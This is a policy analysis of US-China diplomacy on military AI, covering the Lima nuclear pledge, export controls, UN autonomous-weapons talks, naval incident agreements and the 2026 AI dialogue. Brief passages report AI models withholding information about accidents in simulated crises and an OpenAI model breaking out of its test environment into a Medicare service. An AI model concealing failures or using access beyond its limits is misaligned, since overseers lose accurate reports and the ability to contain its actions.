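Sullivan grants that the pledge may sound like "low-hanging fruit". But he argues that no security agreement with Beijing is easy, and that Lima proved two countries competing hard over AI can still manage some of its risks together. At the time he told reporters that he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He wanted to "start somewhere" because he saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything about either technology.

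Sceptics think the leaders gave up nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered the alternative. Politicians rarely want to give away their most important power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi, can authorise a launch. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly conclude that each side would have kept people in control whatever the other did, which left only the timing and setting of the announcement to negotiate. Even Vaddi, who considers it a win to get the same sentence into both countries' summaries, "wouldn't call it an agreement".

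The sceptics are probably right that the pledge changed nobody's nuclear plans. Since neither country had to slow anything down, the pledge is poor evidence of whether China is willing to do so. Like Beijing's other statements about human control, it is also weak evidence of sincerity.

But a pledge can strain diplomatic relations even if it requires no military sacrifice. If Sullivan is right about Russia, Xi accepted some friction with a close partner to make a joint statement with a rival. Sullivan has an interest in making his own achievement look difficult, but China's earlier refusal to sign a similar text suggests that its agreement was not automatic.

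Their common interest also makes the pledge more durable than some earlier promises. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that agreement as short-lived and impossible to enforce. A government can profit from stealing trade secrets as long as it isn't caught. It would gain much less from secretly letting software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the lack of inspectors matters less for the narrow Lima pledge. The lack of inspectors would matter a great deal for a promise to keep AI out of early warning, where cheating might bring a real advantage.

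The same reasoning suggests that success in Lima will be hard to repeat. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for a dialogue on AI safety. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of meaningful progress. Six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Both groups were tiny, and Kimmel found most of the participants through personal contacts, but the former officials' caution is worth taking seriously because they have negotiated with Beijing.

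In October 2026, The Harvard Crimson reported that Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected some kind of diplomacy to become unavoidable. He does not claim that the Lima pledge opened the way to limits on AI development.

### Chips for safety

At Geneva the Chinese wanted to discuss chips and the Americans wanted to discuss safety. An obvious compromise was a "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer writes that such a deal was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again.

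McGuire, who worked on chip export controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would close the gap in AI. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Trading chips for safety commitments would also be unequal, because the US can't take chips back once they are in a Chinese data centre, while China could quietly drop a commitment that nobody can verify. China could also use the chips to train military models.

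Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the other side. He told The Wire China that the controls are "an act of aggression" and have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the US should be willing to bargain over them. The analyst Paul Triolo doesn't go that far, but warns that openly trying to hold China back will make technical safety talks harder.

The 2013 race model, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, helps show what the two camps disagree about. A lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1 mean a 60% risk of disaster. Suppose a chip deal cut the lead to 0.3. The risk would fall to 40% if the deal also cut enmity to 0.5, but rise to 67% if enmity fell only to 0.9. At these values, the deal makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by more than a quarter. Mallaby's case therefore depends on the deal building considerable trust, and two years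 of arguments over export controls give little reason to expect that.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of safety talks altogether. They don't want the US to offer chips in exchange for safety commitments or to use the talks to hold back Chinese models. The Lima pledge shows that safety and chips can be discussed separately, at least for a modest statement. China may also have become less interested in trading safety commitments for chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the discussion when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting relief.

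### Two years without formal talks

Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima, and Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that Trump would stand by the statement. The American policy did survive, and Vaddi noted in 2026 that a Pentagon spokesperson had confirmed the requirement for a human to remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks between the Geneva session and 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to revive them. China had raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when the two leaders met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In May 2026, CNAS was still urging the two governments to have experts work out what the Lima pledge would require in practice.

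## Multilateral declarations on military AI

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States and China held only one formal session of talks on AI, while dozens of other governments wrote principles for its military use. They worked through a declaration that Washington drafted, a series of summits, and the United Nations. The resulting texts cover far more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi dealt with in Lima, but none of them obliges a country to give up a weapon. China has stayed out of most of them, and the US has pulled back since Trump returned to office.

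### The Political Declaration of 2023

The US State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a final version that November. The declaration, which is not legally binding, lists ten measures states should take, including checking that new systems are lawful, having senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, testing systems throughout their lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but not China or Russia.

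Under the February version, states should also keep people in control of every step critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which was already American policy. The final version omits this. A year later, Xi accepted a narrower form of the principle, which gave the United States and China a shared nuclear rule that the declaration, though written for countries friendly to the United States, does not contain.

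The declaration changed little at the Pentagon, because it mostly restated Pentagon policy. It was more useful to smaller armed forces that had no policy of their own, and in 2024 the endorsing states began meeting to compare how they test and oversee AI. But the declaration asks for "appropriate" testing and leaves each state to judge what that means, so Hegseth did not have to withdraw the United States from it to create a board that can waive testing rules.

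### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in February 2023. Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States backing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Backed it | Backed it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Backed it | Declined |
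| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

The first text contained little beyond calls for national strategies and respect for existing law. The Seoul text was more specific and brought back the full principle of human control over nuclear weapons, including the steps that inform a decision. China declined to endorse it, then accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. This suggests that Beijing objected to the wider wording or to the forum, not to human control of the launch decision itself.

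The signatories in A Coruña affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits but did not want to restrain themselves while adversaries kept developing the technology. His description fits a binding treaty better than this text, which would have reduced a signatory's fighting power by almost nothing.

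Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to a fear that international rules would slow development and erode a first-mover advantage, and to Washington's preference for writing rules within its own alliances. The first explanation repeats the falling-behind argument, which is weak here because a non-binding text could hardly slow the Pentagon down. The second fits the 2023 declaration but not A Coruña, where U.S. allies Britain, France, Germany and South Korea all signed.

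The summits' main practical result was to put military AI on the UN's agenda. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has dealt separately with autonomous weapons and with military AI in general. It decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations.

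| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2024 | Military AI in general | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| November 2025, in committee | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. The resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025 that covered ethics and human rights as well as the laws of war. The US joined Russia in voting against a new resolution in 2025, while China abstained. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, stressed that the new resolution urged states to finish their work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiation". Washington probably objected to that wording, since much of the rest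 was mild. The General Assembly even recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

The resolution on military AI in general led to UN exchanges in June 2026, which have not produced any rules. The exchanges matter because AI that only recommends targets falls outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warned that protection for civilians could gradually weaken as armed forces substitute a model's probabilities for legal judgment.

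### The Geneva weapons convention

The UN talks closest to a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined. Its protocols restrict particular weapons. One, adopted in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army had yet used widely. The US and China both joined it later. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block them. TRANSCEND's *Killer Robots* accuses India, Israel, Russia and the US of using that power to stall talks on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has held since 2017.

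In 2023 the members asked the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The experts met for 30 days over three years. By July 2026 they had a draft that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considered a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The US and Russia then weakened the text. On the last day, their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final text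 also dropped explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and all mention of design and development.

In June, Trump ordered American agencies to ensure their AI was reliable. Three months later, his diplomats struck the same requirement from a text that would have applied to Russia too. They may have objected less to the standard than to letting other governments define it, especially while the Pentagon was still revising its own directive on autonomous weapons. But Americans who worry about reckless rivals have reason to regret the deletion, because it removed some of the few words in any international text that criticised the kind of weapon those rivals are said to be building.

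The following week, governments discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate called the passages on human judgment "critical advances" and proposed that states tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China welcomed the report in a few sentences and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Because the US and Russia had already objected to the stronger draft, China never had to reveal whether it would have accepted it.

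The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. By then, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the campaign's count cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

On the last night, supporters gave up one element after another, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A "protocol", which would have been binding, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions". At about 2 a.m. the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.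 Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules.

The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument, and states will then decide whether it should bind them. This is a small advance on the 2023 instructions, which asked only for elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. No country has withdrawn a weapon because of these talks. Activists say that armed drones able to choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts.

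### One clause in several texts

Nearly every text refers to human judgment or control, and the wording determines which weapons it affects. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a district for six hours and attack any vehicle its software identifies as carrying troops, with nobody approving the individual attacks.

| Text | Wording | What the commander would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | A "responsible human chain of command and control" | Answer for the drone and know its limits |
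| Seoul summit, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement" | Whatever the government considers appropriate |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limit the area, time, targets and number of attacks, and have a way to stop the drone |
| ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Use only against "military objectives by nature", never against people | Cancel the mission |

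The ICRC would rule out autonomous attacks on vehicles carrying troops because such a vehicle can be an ordinary bus. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars do not switch to civilian use like this, so the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on them. Its proposal would therefore restrict an armed force heavily in a city but only slightly in a naval war.

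The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) would allow the mission but limit its scope. Its list of measures restricts the drone more than the general phrase does, yet states argued over the phrase for years. In 2025, Australia, Brazil, Germany and Britain supported the phrase, Israel, Russia and the US opposed it, and Austria and Belgium would have preferred to add "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

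The text adopted in September 2026 still requires human judgment, but governments already disagree about what that means. American and Turkish diplomats called the requirement "control and human judgment". In that phrase, "human" may describe only the judgment, which would mean software could exercise the control. Turkey also told the United Nations that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch reads the text as affirming that both the control and the judgment must be human.

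How much a treaty restricts depends on its definitions as much as on its duties. The Geneva text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Before the text was adopted, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the experts understood an exception for a "specific group of targets". If officers pick out a particular tank formation and send a drone against it, the exception applies because they have chosen the group. If they tell the drone to find and attack tanks in general, it counts as an autonomous weapon. Maven falls outside the definition because an officer approves each strike. A treaty based on the Geneva text would not have applied to the targeting of the school in Minab.

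In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban could be meaningless. It would cover only weapons that had all five listed features, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the PLA could keep buying swarms that an officer can recall.

### Checking limits on software

Even a well-worded limit on autonomy is hard to verify. Two drones can have the same camera, engine, radio and warhead even if only one waits for an operator to confirm each target. An inspector would have to read the software to tell them apart. A technician could replace that software an hour after the inspector left, and one update can reach thousands of drones in a day.

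Armed forces also have good reasons to keep inspectors away from a weapon's code, because the code would help an enemy deceive or jam the weapon. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data.

Observing a weapon in use may not show whether it selected its own target. If a drone hits a tank after jamming has cut its radio link, an operator may have chosen that tank earlier, or the drone may have found it alone, and the two attacks look the same from outside. Whether the drone meets the Geneva definition depends on what an officer decided before launch, and only the officer's own side has a record of that.

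Secure records could solve part of the problem. For every attack, a military would record who approved it, when, and what the sensors showed. Each day it would calculate a digital fingerprint of the records, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It would give only the fingerprint to a neutral body, so the records would stay secret. If another state disputed an attack, the military could open that day's file, and the neutral body could check that nobody had edited it since. If the file showed that officers had approved every target within a second, it would also reveal that human control was only nominal.

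This method cannot show that the military made the records honestly or recorded every attack. A government that expects to break the rules would not take part. Secure records would therefore work best between states that both want to prove a particular attack was an accident, which is also when an incident channel is useful.

### Whether the wider route is worth the effort

Most of the laws of war also lack inspectors. When they work, it is because military lawyers review weapons and officers train their troops to follow the rules. A written duty to limit where and for how long a drone operates could affect behaviour in the same way, but it would have more effect in countries where courts, journalists and legislators can expose a violation. The best US argument against a binding treaty that nobody can check is therefore that it might slow the American armed forces more than the PLA. How much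 that matters depends on the clause. Requiring an off switch would hardly limit a military, whereas a ban on attacking people without human approval could matter a lot against an invading army.

Supporters of the multilateral route argue that international norms outlast a single administration, but the record is mixed. The US backed the Seoul text under Biden and refused the next one under Trump, and the number of states endorsing the summit texts fell by almost half. But Trump's diplomats stayed in the Geneva talks and accepted a common definition of autonomous weapons, which governments had failed to agree on for a decade.

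A stronger reason to involve other countries is that many of them make or use these weapons. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind Israel, Turkey, Russia, Ukraine or their customers.

A neutral venue can also make agreement easier for a government that doesn't want to be seen accepting a rival's proposal, but it can make agreement harder for China. Sullivan thought China hesitated over the nuclear pledge partly because it did not want to differ openly from Russia. Russia takes part in the Geneva talks, and China can stay on good terms with it by saying little.

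Requiring consensus makes agreement harder as more states take part. If each of ten military powers independently had an 80% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all ten would accept it would be about 11%, compared with 64% for two powers. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help to explain why the Geneva text lost its strongest provisions. A bilateral agreement needs fewer signatures and can be more specific.

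States that want binding rules could leave the convention and write a treaty without the major powers. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997. The US, Russia and China never joined their treaty, but the US barely used such mines in the following decades. In September, India, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks on autonomous weapons this way.

The mine treaty also shows that norms may not last. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need mines to stop one. They worried more about falling behind a dangerous neighbour than about abandoning a rule they had kept for years. Countries near Russia or China would probably treat a ban on autonomous drones the same way, unless it let them use the drones they thought they needed for defence.

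## Naval incident agreements as a model for AI talks

Most supporters of talks between Washington and Beijing want something more modest than a weapons ban. CNAS (2026) expects the two countries to remain fierce rivals and argues that talks can, at best, keep AI from starting a crisis and help leaders stop a crisis from becoming a war. Supporters often cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which both navies followed while they continued to compete. The US and China signed a looser naval agreement in 1998, which has worked much less well.

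### The US-Soviet agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other. Ships bumped, aircraft flew low over decks, and gunners aimed at the other side in mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass of the carrier Essex, killing its whole crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

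The US proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, which they kept away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Their rules were about seamanship. Ships had to stay clear of the other navy's formations and of carriers launching aircraft. Surveillance ships could follow a fleet, but only at a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights into its bridge. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

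After an incident, naval attachés in the two capitals passed on the details, and officers from both navies met every year to review how the agreement was working. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet. Ships had to signal when they were exercising with submarines, but the agreement had no rules for how two submerged submarines should behave towards each other.

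Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to figures Pedrozo cites. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident.

The agreement may not deserve all the credit. Redden and Saunders (2012) note in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before there was any agreement, then rose again in 1970. They think both governments negotiated mainly because they feared escalation. It also helped that Soviet surveillance ships had become as exposed to harassment as American ones, and that relations were improving. The two navies might have behaved better for the same reasons even without an agreement.

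The early 1980s are better evidence for the agreement itself, because relations were bad by then. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around one of its ships in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim the US had breached the agreement. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings. When the Soviets came to Washington the next year, the Americans took them to a home and garden store.

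In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The US had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Warmer relations can't explain either change. Lehman was building a much larger fleet to fight the Soviets, so his testimony supports the claim that rivals can reduce accidents without slowing their military buildups.

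The agreement was less effective against deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet frigates bumped two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to challenge a Soviet claim about the right of passage.

### The US-China agreement of 1998

In January 1998, the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* in Beijing. The agreement, better known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, provides for yearly meetings of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings if both sides want them. Its suggested topics include avoiding accidents, but it sets no rules for ships or aircraft.

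| | US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | US-China agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for crews | Detailed | None |
| Reporting an incident | Through naval attachés | No set procedure |
| Who attends | Mainly naval officers | Officers and civilian officials |
| Agenda | How the agreement is working | Whatever both sides accept |
| Meetings in bad times | Continued after the invasion of Afghanistan | China has cancelled them |

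Redden and Saunders also found that the Americans came to the meetings wanting procedures to prevent collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues. The meetings were supposed to be annual but fell behind schedule. The April 2002 session was only the third, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002).

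The first big test of the 1998 agreement came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese naval fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The agreement gave the two sides somewhere to argue about the collision, at a special meeting in Guam that September, but it had done little to help while the crew was held.

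Better rules might not have prevented the collision. China regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile, and Redden and Saunders argue that it harasses American ships and planes to make their missions too risky. A government that wants encounters to be dangerous has a reason to ignore safety rules. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more." The two countries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before.

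### Hotlines that nobody answers

Military contacts between the two countries have long risen and fallen with politics. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* traces this pattern from the US suspension of contacts after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, through the 1995–96 Taiwan crisis, to the 2001 collision. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024.

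On 4 February 2023, during that gap, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but Beijing declined. A direct telephone link had connected the two defence ministries since 2008, so the obstacle was political. Kurt Campbell, the Biden White House's Asia policy coordinator, had said in 2021 that when the US used its hotlines to China, they rang for hours in an empty room.

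CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) treated the balloon episode as a reason to agree on confidence-building measures for military AI. But the episode is also a reason to doubt that Beijing would use them when they were most needed. If China wants American surveillance to feel risky, it has little reason to use a hotline that makes that surveillance safer, and refusing a call is an easy way to show anger.

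The channels have since improved. Robson reported in Stars and Stripes that Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China, said in July 2026 that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years". In November the two militaries held their second working group of the year and their annual session in Shanghai. They reviewed how crews had followed the rules of behaviour and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

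Xinhua linked those meetings to the consensus between Trump and Xi, a link that is encouraging only while the consensus lasts. At the event where Smith spoke, China's ambassador listed four red lines, beginning with Taiwan, the subject of the dispute that stopped the meetings in 2022.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want to adapt the 1998 format to AI. Their standing dialogue would have four tasks:

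- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- set procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consult afterwards and review what happened

The two governments would set up a coordinating group in phases, led by appointed representatives and with subgroups for particular subjects. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, on both the military and civilian sides. For military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing naval meetings and the defence ministries' policy talks and telephone link.

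They think such a dialogue can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides gain something practical or strategic. The history of the 1998 agreement supports these conditions mostly by showing what happens without them. Its meetings were irregular for years, and the two sides never fully agreed on their purpose. The experience of Kimmel, a former diplomat, also supports these conditions. He writes that past US-China dialogues turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues.

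A narrow scope will be the hardest condition to meet. The 1972 agreement covered ships and aircraft on the high seas, while the proposed dialogue would cover everything from drones to commercial models. The 2024 Geneva talks also showed how easily discussion of AI turns to chips. Starting in phases should help if the first phase is small. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 already overlaps with the third task, but without agreed definitions, officials on each side would have to guess which failures to report.

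### How confidence-building measures are supposed to work

Lonergan writes that confidence-building measures such as the incident channel could reduce both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody ordered, such as a malfunction, while inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that the other side misreads. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat, a misreading that better software would not have prevented.

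Lonergan notes that Beijing judges the risks of AI partly by whether they threaten the Communist Party's rule. This could make it hard to agree on what counts as an incident. A Chinese official might want to report a chatbot that helps people organise protests, which an American official would not consider an incident.

A guilty government can also use a hotline. Suppose an AI agent from China shuts down part of an American power grid, and Washington thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Beijing then calls to say it was an accident. Suppose also that Beijing would make this call after 90% of real accidents.

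| How often Beijing would falsely claim an accident after an attack | Chance of an accident if Beijing calls | Chance of an accident if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

If lying is easy, the call barely changes the odds. It is much more useful if Beijing has to support its claim with records that are hard to fake. Silence counts against Beijing in both rows, because Washington would expect an innocent government to call. If Beijing refused to use the line for some other reason, as it did after the balloon, Washington might mistake a protest for an admission of guilt. A hotline that one side treats as a diplomatic favour could therefore make a crisis worse.

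CNAS (2024) reported that scenario exercises suggest confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, so even a well-run channel may not be enough at that point. These measures are probably most useful earlier, when officials still have time to check each other's accounts.

### Where the naval analogy breaks down

When two warships collide, both crews know at once, and each can see the other's flag. An AI failure may leave no such evidence. If a faulty model ranks a harmless fishing fleet as a threat, the officers using it may not notice the error. If they then fire missiles, the rival will see the attack without knowing that a faulty model led to it.

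The 1972 agreement also worked largely through complaints, with each navy describing at the yearly reviews what it had seen the other do. But an AI incident channel would often need a government to report a failure its rival had not noticed. A closer precedent is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which Lawfare suggests as a model along with the 1963 hotline. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. However, a possible nuclear explosion is easy to define and almost impossible to hide.

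*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists choices that any reporting system requires, including who must report, whether events that only could have caused harm count, and what happens to those who fail to report. Reports of near misses are the most useful because people can learn from them before anyone dies, but near misses are also the easiest incidents to conceal. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models sometimes withheld information about accidents on their own side to gain an advantage.

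Civilian ownership is also a problem for this model. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships blocked the path of the American surveillance ship Impeccable. Pedrozo used such cases to argue that an agreement between navies would miss much of the harassment, since China could leave it to civilian vessels. With AI this gap is much larger, because companies build the frontier models and often notice a failure first. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, companies are the best placed to record incidents, but doing so can expose them to lawsuits. Godek and Elmgren would bring companies into the dialogue. A company would still hesitate to send Beijing a report that American plaintiffs might obtain and its Chinese competitors could use.

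Admitting a failure may also reveal a weakness. If the US accurately reported that a certain pattern of radar noise had confused one of its drones, the PLA would learn how to confuse the next one. The US could leave out the cause and report only where the drone was and that nobody had ordered its move. That would often be enough to prevent retaliation, but China couldn't check whether the account was true. Outside verification of software is too difficult to solve this problem soon.

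The analogy works best for uncrewed craft that share the sea and air with crewed ships and planes. Under existing rules, a vessel that its crew cannot control shows two red lights at night. CNAS proposed in 2024 that the US and China create similar signals for uncrewed craft that their operators can no longer control. But such a signal would also show that a drone is easy to steal. China seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in 2016, within sight of the ship that was about to recover it, and returned it five days later. A rule on signals would therefore need to include a promise not to take drones that display them.

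For AI that acts through computer networks, Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by groups outside government, including measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. This avoids much of the problem of admissions, because a government can report a criminal's attack without confessing to a failure by its own armed forces. It would not help much with military accidents, but officials could learn whether the other side responds and whether its information is reliable. The naval officers who meet each year could draft a rule for drone boats, but they have no authority over a company whose AI agent has got into a foreign power grid. Washington and Beijing would need to include other people in talks about such cases.

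## The US-China talks of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi decided to start official talks on AI, which their governments had not held since 2024. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Trump still wanted to win, and Lonergan noted that he said that month that "whoever wins AI wins". In November, according to Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI.

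### Why an administration set on winning agreed to talk

Trump's team took office with little interest in such talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming officials to continue the Biden-era dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire". By May, the same person said, "that's all changed".

The main cause of the talks was Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find serious flaws in software. Officials said it had alarmed both governments, and before Trump's trip to Beijing the two sides quietly explored an emergency channel. Bessent expected similar advances from Google and OpenAI. His department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

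The United States and China could both face this danger because their banks and power companies run much of the same software. A flaw that a model finds in one country probably exists in the other, and a criminal gang could exploit it in both. In May, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from groups outside government, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

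Pursuing that aim through a strict rule against spreading powerful models would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a gang can download them, while the leading American companies mostly sell access. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter.

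Over the summer, reports that AI agents had left their test environments raised another concern. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records were accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Medicare incident was embarrassing, but a similar intrusion into a rival's air-defence network could look like the start of an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed to the growing number of incidents with frontier models and found it remarkable that the two governments had not held an official dialogue for more than two years.

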